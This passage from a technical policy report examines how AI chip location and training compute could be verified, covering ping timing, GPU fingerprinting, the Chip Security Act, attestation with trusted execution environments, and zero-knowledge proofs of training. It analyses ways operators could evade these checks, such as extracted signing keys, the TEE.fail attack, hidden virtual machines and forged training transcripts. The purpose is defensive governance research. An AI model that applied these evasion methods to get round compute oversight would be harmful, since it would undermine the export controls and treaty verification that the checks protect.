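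Fleet Intelligence is still useful for the narrower job of tracking chips. It is free, it uses less than 1% of a host's processor time, and more than 100,000 GPUs already report to it. An operator can install the agent today, whereas a new hardware security feature would take years to design and would be missing from every chip already sold.

The tool mainly makes casual diversion harder. A provider that resells a few servers after delivery may otherwise only have to worry about an occasional visit. With the tool in use, it has to explain why those machines were never enrolled or why they stopped reporting, or falsify their data for as long as Nvidia expects to receive it. A determined smuggler with technical help might manage that, but a dishonest manager with eight spare GPUs and a buyer may well decide the sale is not worth the trouble, particularly if a false report to an auditor would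 become evidence against the company.

Nvidia also has more leverage here than it had over miners. A miner already owned the card and lost nothing by removing the limiter, but a cloud provider wants next year's chips and can lose access to them. US authorities can also impose heavy fines where they have jurisdiction. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegal exports worth about $126 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

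Honest providers could benefit too. US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies it. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the company by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs, but outsiders cannot verify that count. For Blackwell and later chips, a provider in the same position could produce a year of daily signed evidence that its GPUs were still running and that it could still reach them. It would then only have to prove where they were.

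## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be fairly close to the sender. A verifier can use this to check a chip's location without taking the operator's word for it. Engineers call the method delay-based or ping-based location verification, where a ping is a short message that asks for an immediate reply. Nvidia's location software works this way, using servers Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

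### From a delay to a distance

The verifier needs servers at known places, called landmarks. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark picks a random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The operator's network and host pass the number on to the chip.
3. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends the signature back the same way.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key. The random number serves as a nonce, so the operator cannot reuse an earlier reply.
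5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The chip's maximum distance from the landmark is d = v × t / 2, where t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Dividing by two accounts for the message travelling there and back. A round trip of 20 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark.

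The chip is probably closer than 2,000 km, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment queues messages, and signing takes time. If signing and queueing took 8 of the 20 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 1,200 km away. But the verifier cannot tell how much of the time these delays took, so it has to allow for the full 2,000 km.

Whether 2,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the border in question. The Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 20-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore does not quite rule out that the chip is in China, but a 15-millisecond reply does. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves very little time for signing.

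Timing replies to a single landmark places the chip within a circle but doesn't show its direction from the landmark. If two landmarks 3,000 km apart each get a reply within 20 milliseconds, the chip must be inside both circles, which overlap in a lens about 1,000 km wide and 2,600 km long. A third landmark can shrink the area further. If the circles do not overlap, no single chip can have sent both replies, and somebody has probably copied the chip's key.

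One nearby landmark often narrows down a chip's location more than several distant ones, since a single 2-millisecond reply puts the chip within 200 km of it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. A system that covered only likely smuggling routes could use fewer, and its operator could rent the servers from cloud companies.

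### What the operator can fake

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares timing a chip's replies with two more familiar ways of locating a device.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | About $200 is enough to fake it, and the signal may not reach indoors |
| Nearby phone masts or wifi routers | 50 to 500 metres | It relies on insecure public equipment, and the chip would typically need an antenna |
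| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs a network of secure landmarks |

Timed replies are by far the least precise way to locate a chip, but they are much harder to fake. With GPS, the device reports its own position, so an operator who controls the host can replace the coordinates. The host also handles every message in a timed check. It can delay the signed reply, but it cannot make it arrive sooner or change it without invalidating the signature.

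Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from a Singapore landmark to a chip there and back. The operator can make the chip seem further away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

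A slow reply is weak evidence, because a busy network has the same effect as a deliberate delay. Since congestion can only add time, the verifier can repeat the ping many times and keep the fastest reply. An honest operator has a reason to help, because a quick reply shows that the chip is close enough to be where it should be. If a chip's fastest reply over a month is still too slow, the verifier has reason to ask the operator for an explanation. AI Frontiers notes that a large added delay could widen the chip's possible location to the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

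Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that an operator can easily route pings through proxy networks. This defeats a system that looks up the chip's internet address, but the detour adds distance and therefore delay. A proxy close to the landmark could reply quickly only if it could sign on the chip's behalf.

The distance calculation is more vulnerable to a wrong assumption about speed. A verifier might measure ordinary internet traffic, find that it effectively covers 100 km per millisecond, and conclude that a chip with a 20-millisecond round trip is within 1,000 km. IAPS warns that an operator could get faster replies than the verifier expects by using dark fibre, which is cable it does not share with other traffic. The chip could then be almost 2,000 km away. A verifier can avoid this error by assuming the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per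 millisecond, which no cable or radio link can exceed, but the same reply then only shows that the chip is within 3,000 km.

### Identifying the chip without a key

The signature identifies the chip only while the key stays inside it. An owner who copied the key could send the GPU elsewhere and leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the pings promptly and with correct signatures. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia does not design the features protecting the key to resist advanced physical attacks.

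Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. In their test program, a GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. The program also takes a random number, called a seed, that changes the race, so each seed gives the chip a different fingerprint. Someone would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds and check both the fingerprint that comes back and how long it took to arrive.

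They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, doing ten runs with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from a single run and 100% of the time when they took the better match from two runs (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

That is a good result for a first attempt, but telling 24 GPUs apart is far easier than telling hundreds of thousands apart. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes or years of use. Nobody has yet ruled out that an owner with plenty of computing power could simulate the chip well enough to predict its answers.

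Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, over a hundred times as long as the 20-millisecond round trip in the example above. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km further away without changing the total response time. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might gain time by optimising the program or overclocking the GPU (running it above its normal speed). A usable version of the program would have to be much faster, or so well optimised that nobody could speed it up.

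The seeds also run out, because the verifier can safely use each one only once. Daily checks for five years would need about 1,825 seeds. At eight recorded runs per seed, as in the test, the manufacturer would have to spend almost 12 hours fingerprinting each GPU before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce that to less than two hours, which seems more realistic.

### CSET's case for pings and inspectors

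The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET judged methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It considers pings more robust than other ways of locating chips remotely, inventory software, and inspections done by video or by mailing hardware to an inspector.

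CSET recommends using pings for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up on leads from the pings. Pings cost less than inspections and are easier to scale to large numbers of chips. But they can't show why a chip has stopped replying, so someone usually has to check in person.

CSET describes the cost of such a system as "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure covers only pings, with no new hardware, while CSET's system needs inspectors and an organisation to run it. Even if IAPS is right about the software, following up on the results could easily cost more than running the pings.

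CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to check that it is there, even after it has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers. Nvidia, which runs the servers for its own location feature, would have such a conflict.

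CSET thinks location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but would not stop it. It also says that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' value and have received too little attention in the debate. Leads only help an agency that can pursue them, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded. IAPS expects pings combined with a central register of chips to make large-scale deception impractical for most smugglers, but makes an exception for states. That exception is large because the export controls are mainly aimed at China's government.

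### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House followed with their own version within a week. The bill would require exported AI chips to come with some way of detecting diversion. Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original House text, defined the permitted mechanisms in a single general phrase that covered software, firmware, hardware and physical security. A later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June, lists what would count:

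- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

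Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the bill does not guarantee that anyone will use pings. The company statements come closest to ordinary self-reporting, although a US company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could have time to rearrange the racks beforehand.

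The deadlines in Huizenga's amendment run from the day the bill becomes law. If that happens in December 2026, they fall as follows:

| Time after enactment | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
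| 2 years | December 2028 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

Commerce would then have up to two more years to require any stronger mechanisms, so the wait could last until the end of 2030. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, rather than a year. Commerce can act sooner, but the bill doesn't require it to.

The June amendment also weakened the wording on reports to the government. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required a rule obliging someone to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. Under the amendment, the rule "may include" such a duty. Without it, a chipmaker could notice that a batch of GPUs had stopped replying and not tell the government, unless Commerce used its separate power to demand location records.

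Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act have argued at length about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The bill bars anyone from interpreting it as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That should reassure buyers who fear that Washington will use this law to switch off their chips. But the bill does not prohibit a chipmaker from building in its own kill switch, so Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the provision when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

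Under the same list of limits, the bill cannot be read as obliging Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This makes the first checks quicker to introduce, since chips already in production could use them, but they would rely on whatever protection the signing key has today. The bill does not cover chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

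### The dispute and the defence bill

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Industry executives have also warned that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say it would shift market share to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Hoefer adds that law-abiding companies would bear most of the costs, while experienced smugglers would keep operating through resellers and shell companies.

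Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account of what Nvidia thinks is possible. He told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had said that of course they could do it, but that they had never put this in writing. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that reported the interview, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment or confirm his account. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt such tracking voluntarily.

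Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's products support it. TRT World reported that the company had demonstrated its location feature privately before releasing it, and Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. It is hard to argue that the basic technique is unworkable when the largest chipmaker has built it. It is fairer to call it "untested", if that means nobody knows how well it works against smugglers with money and engineers. The commercial objection is separate, because even a perfectly reliable tracker could put off foreign buyers, particularly if they suspect a backdoor.

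The bill has nevertheless come close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Senators put a companion version into their annual defence bill, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose approval the bill needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Eastland reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes.

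Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not passed this one by 4 December. Senate leader John Thune had started the procedure for a larger package that might include it, and said that negotiators were still talking and might release the text that weekend. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, says the main disagreement is over funding for the war with Iran. Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

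### Location and use

A timed reply contains a random number and a signature, but nothing about the chip's work. This is an advantage for customers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the method would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". But it also means that a verifier can't tell from the replies whether a customer is following a rule about what the chip may compute.

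Pings could still help estimate compute by setting a minimum chip count. If 10,000 H100s all reply from within 50 km of a landmark, the verifier has good evidence that at least 10,000 are there. But unregistered GPUs do not reply, so pings cannot set the maximum that a compute threshold requires. Pings also cannot show whether the chips are in use, because idle chips would send the same replies.

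## Signed statements from the chip: attestation and trusted execution environments

In a timed location check, the chip signs only a random number. Attestation uses the same kind of key to sign a description of the firmware and code that a machine started with. Fleet Intelligence uses a version that covers only the GPU. A server in a protected mode can also attest to the program that sends the GPU its work, so the verifier learns more about what the machine is used for.

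### From a factory key to a pass

Nvidia has published few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together for the H100 from patents, driver code and their own experiments:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU and certifies the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the secret key.
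2. When the GPU starts, each stage of its firmware checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage before running it.
3. The GPU hashes its firmware and mixes the result with its built-in secret to produce a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key. The factory key certifies the new one.
4. On request, the GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
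5. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values. A single mismatch means a fail.

Some of the certificates come through the driver, so the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, on which all the others depend.

The program that controls the GPU runs on the server's main processor, so the processor has to attest to it. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can create a confidential virtual machine, which is a separate computer in software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never gets. This is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), which is meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. The processor hashes the virtual machine's contents at launch and signs the hash.

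Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends this protection to the GPU. The processor and GPU set up shared keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, and that the newer B100 encrypts both.

Intel warns that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own and recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together. Its attestation service checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, so the verifier depends on both manufacturers. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs needs at least 1,250 requests.

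### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine device started a program with a known hash, so the verifier can tell a published monitor from a modified copy. The verifier still needs a way to confirm that the published source code produces a program with that hash.

Known code can still do forbidden things, because a training program reads its data and settings from files. The same program, with the same hash, could train a small permitted model one day and a large forbidden one the next. To prevent this, the measurement has to include every setting that matters, which is difficult even for companies that are trying to do it. Gloria Z (2026) reports in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI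 service. She also points out that a measurement taken at launch doesn't show what happened later. Someone could exploit an operating system flaw to change the program after the processor has measured it.

The report also doesn't show how much work the machine did, since it contains hashes rather than a count of operations. The approved program could keep a count and send it to the verifier, but it could count only its own work. The operator can run something else in a second confidential virtual machine on the same server, and the approved program cannot detect it because the two virtual machines are isolated from each other.

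Gloria Z wrote her analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and it gives her own views. She considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, whose operator hides 1% of the computing. If the GPUs ran at peak speed, the hidden part would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it would take about 290 days, which is still short enough to worry a treaty partner.

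The verifier could require every GPU to attest to approved code. This would narrow the gap, but according to Gu and colleagues, a hostile operator can move GPUs between virtual machines, so the verifier would have to repeat the check often.

Confidential-computing mode also makes the GPU harder to observe from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, small memory locations that hold its settings and status, and found that the share returning a nonzero value fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential-computing mode. This helps customers keep secrets, but a verifier may have to get more of its data from the approved program.

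### Protecting the customer from the operator

A hospital that rents GPUs to analyse patient records may not want the cloud company's staff to read them. Chipmakers designed confidential computing for customers like this. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the aim as preventing a system's owners and operators from getting unauthorised access to users' data. The hospital chooses the code, asks for the attestation, and can withhold the key to its encrypted records until it gets a valid report.

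A developer that runs its own data centre already has the model and the data, so nobody there needs the report to be true, whereas a false report would harm the hospital. The developer can train without the protected mode unless someone outside can detect this and penalise it. It may also have written the code that it is attesting to.

The other difference is physical access. A cloud company has guards to keep strangers away from its servers and little reason to take one apart to steal from a customer. A prover that owns its servers can move one to a laboratory, work on it undisturbed for months, and ruin several others while it learns.

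In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access and, according to SecurityWeek, equipment costing under $1,000. They obtained signing keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. They also made false attestations pass, including for Nvidia's confidential computing (The Hacker News, 2025). A prover with such a key could attest to code it never ran.

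Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Both replies fit what the companies sell to cloud customers, but they leave a verifier with no fix to wait for. A technical paper that Intel (2026) updated in April shows how much the protection of data in memory depends on the type of attack:

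| Protection | Software attack | Physical attack, basic mode | Physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps data secret | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Prevents tampering | Yes | No | Partly |
| Prevents replay of old data | Yes | No | No |

### What changed in 2026

Intel's main response has been to help verifiers find out who has the machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it on a server in a basement. The resulting Intel attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre.

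*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's draft format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer is either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel. The verifier checks that the machine's identity in the statement matches the identity in the attestation. Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default, long enough for a server to change hands more than once, although the draft advises shorter periods.

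A cloud customer can use this to check that its data is going to the company it chose. A verifier checking a developer's own cluster already knows who owns it, so a statement signed by the developer would add little. But the draft lets someone other than the owner sign. An independent guard company could inspect a server each month and sign a new statement, which would be better evidence that nobody had tampered with the server.

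Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a protected mode for an entire rack of Vera Rubin GPUs. In June 2026, Nvidia gave a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit about attesting to dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system. Attesting to them together might make it harder to leave a GPU out of a rack's report, but it doesn't address what an owner can do to the rack.

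### Monitoring that keeps users' data private

Monitoring detailed enough to detect misuse of an AI model could also expose users' conversations. Gloria Z thinks TEEs could avoid this by letting an auditor check how a service handles data without seeing the data. In her proposal, every request to a model goes through an approved program that applies safety filters and access controls. The program records how much computing each request uses and regularly adds a summary to a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. It passes suspicious conversations to a second private system, which decides how to respond. The auditor reviews the programs' code and uses attestation to check that the servers are running it.

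Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have already built similar AI services to show users that the company can't read their data. The user's app checks the server's attestation before sending anything, and an auditor could make the same check. Gloria Z sees this as a big advantage, because companies would pay for much of the engineering to attract customers. She also recognises that companies gain little from defending against the most capable attackers, so their products may not meet a treaty's needs.

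These products assume a dishonest operator or service provider seeking a commercial advantage. Locked cages and security cameras can help against a rogue employee, but in a treaty the adversary could be a state that owns the cages, has influence over chipmakers and can call on its intelligence services. Gloria Z expects years of testing and redesign to fix many of the security flaws. She is more worried about two problems with no settled solution: finding all the computing that a prover doesn't report, and trusting the few companies that create and certify the chips' keys. For the first, she suggests combining attestation with power and network measurements, surprise challenges and recomputation of some of the work.

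Her optimism about fixing the flaws is more justified for future chips than for current ones. According to the Ritual employee's survey, no software update can remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. A verifier that wants to use today's servers would have to control physical access to them, for example with its own guards and cameras and with tamper-evident enclosures.

Some blockchain networks have already faced this problem. They used to accept computers from strangers based on a valid attestation. The survey found that every network that responded publicly to the 2025 attacks either already screened operators in some other way or started to.

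The timing of the guards' arrival also matters, because a key the prover extracted before the verifier sealed the server would still work afterwards. The survey describes a factory reset that gives an Intel machine a new identity and invalidates ownership statements tied to the old one. If the verifier supervised this reset and then sealed the server, a key stolen earlier would no longer match an approved machine. Nvidia's factory key is permanent, so a GPU whose key had leaked would need replacing.

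### Companies with a lot to lose

A national regulator may not need attestation that can withstand a hostile state. To forge reports, a large company would need people to obtain the equipment, open its servers and keep the false reports consistent with its other records. Any of those people could go to the authorities. The survey makes this argument about cloud companies that might spy on their customers, quoting the former Google engineer Dionna Glaze, who said that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

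Attestation would also make cheating harder to excuse, because a developer could blame a low utilisation figure on a bad estimate but could not plausibly claim to have extracted a signing key by accident.

The case is stronger still when the developer rents its GPUs, because it then has no physical access to the servers and would need help from the cloud company's staff to use an attack like TEE.fail. The regulator could be fairly confident about which code the developer started, as long as the two companies were independent.

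A company that owns its data centre could keep the secret among fewer people, perhaps a handful of trusted engineers. But it probably wouldn't forge anything if it could just leave some GPUs out of the scheme. A regulator would therefore need a reliable inventory of chips, a rule that every chip must attest, and penalties for companies that break the rule.

The threat of exposure is much weaker between rival states. An engineer who reveals that their government has cheated on a treaty may go to prison, while one who reveals that a company has cheated its regulator may have legal protection as a whistleblower.

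## Proofs the prover writes: training transcripts and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation fails if the prover extracts the signing key, because the verifier relies on the signature alone. The prover could instead supply evidence that the verifier can check by computation on its own machines, without depending on a secret inside the prover's hardware.

### From ownership disputes to arms control

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. Someone who steals a model gets its final weights (parameters) but no record of the training that produced them. The trainer can therefore prove ownership by regularly saving checkpoints (copies of the current weights), along with the training settings and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier reruns parts of the training, starting from one checkpoint and checking whether the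 steps lead to the next. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

That standard makes sense against a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding a forbidden run has already paid that cost, knows the true record, and might be willing to spend as much again on a convincing false one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to this stronger opponent. In its plan, AI chips log snapshots of the weights in their memory at random times. For each snapshot that inspectors find, the developer must provide a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that produced those weights.

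Shavit left open how to tell a true transcript from a false one. Later that year, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a partial answer.

### Checking one transcript

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which divides the run into 18 segments. A check of such a run works like this:

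1. Before training, the prover hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The prover trains the model, then gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The verifier recalculates the seed from the data and confirms that the starting weights and data order match it.
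4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment and picks out suspicious ones, such as those in which the weights moved unusually far.
5. If the seventh segment looks suspicious, the verifier loads checkpoint 6, repeats the 1,000 steps on the listed data, and compares the result with checkpoint 7.

The seed makes it hard to invent a different training history afterwards. Changing one character of the data changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A prover who trained on forbidden text therefore can't simply look for a permitted dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

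A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the main low-compute test checks for this effect. Checkpoint 7 should therefore do unusually well on the data from segment 7, but it won't if the prover made up the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

Even an honest segment doesn't repeat exactly. GPUs add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and because they round as they go, the order affects the total. Small differences grow over 1,000 steps. The verifier therefore accepts checkpoint 7 if

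‖Ŵ − W₇‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₆‖ + ‖W₇ − W₆‖) < ε

W₆ and W₇ are the prover's checkpoints, Ŵ is the verifier's result from repeating the segment, and ‖ ‖ means the distance between two sets of weights. If the segment moved the weights by about 10 units and the verifier's result is 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The verifier can choose the tolerance, ε, by repeating honest segments and measuring how far apart the results are.

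This tolerance gives a forger some freedom, since any checkpoint close enough will pass. The distance also reduces millions of separate differences to one number, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss small changes to the weights, which someone could use to insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input). Because each repeat starts from the prover's own checkpoint, the prover gets the full tolerance again in every segment. But a stricter tolerance would reject honest provers whose hardware rounds a little differently. Other researchers later produced false proofs that passed the checks in early schemes.

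Choi and colleagues also tried adding training data to one segment without recording it in the transcript. They added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because the verifier can't test the model on data it doesn't know about. Repeating the segment's training did reveal it, but the verifier has to pick the right segment to repeat, so a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection.

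The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the prover can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. The verifier needs hardware that can repeat a segment, and it has to see the data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, although two rival states would first have to agree on one.

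### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. To understand how this is possible, it helps to know first that checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it.

Suppose the prover multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, each 1,000 by 1,000, and reports the result as C. Repeating the work takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ, and the prover can't prepare for the check without knowing r in advance.

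That shortcut still requires the verifier to see the grids. To hide them, the prover first rewrites the calculation as a long list of simple equations (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). It then publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes every number in those equations without revealing them. The verifier sends random challenges, and the prover's answers show that the committed numbers satisfy the equations but disclose nothing else about them. In practice, the prover usually derives the challenges itself from a hash of the exchange so far, so the finished proof is a file that anyone can check.

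Such a proof can cover training. With the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a prover who swaps a training example, skips an update or changes a setting has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. But *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public program that checks the proof includes that procedure.

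### What the proofs cost

Verifying a proof takes little computation, often a few seconds or less, but producing one is demanding. Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips get their speed from rounded numbers, and a proof has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fitted on one GPU only because the program processed the model one layer at a time.

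*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for models far smaller than today's. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 (the generation of Nvidia GPU before the H100) to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Xia and colleagues list newer results alongside it:

| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
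|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished 13-billion-parameter model performs as claimed on 512 tokens of the auditor's choice | 131 seconds on one A100, for the operations covered |
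| Attestable | A 31-billion-parameter model produced a given output | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |

Attestable's system is roughly 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, though the comparison is only approximate because the systems differ in security level and number format. Proofs at this speed are starting to look practical for checking that a company serves the model it advertises.

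Proofs of training are much further from being practical. The 10^25 FLOP run used as an example earlier had 17.3 trillion tokens of training data and took 30 days on 10,000 H100s. At zkLLM's speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 21 years to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed that much text. At Attestable's speed, 10,000 H100s would need about a year. Neither figure includes proving how training changed the model's weights. VeriLoRA does prove this for light fine-tuning, where only a small add-on to the model changes, but proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

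### A design for frontier training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed getting around this cost by proving only a sample of the work. Their design has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. The description itself stays private.
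2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, while a separate device hashes the traffic between servers.
3. Once the developer can no longer change this record, the auditor reveals which steps and which numbers to check.
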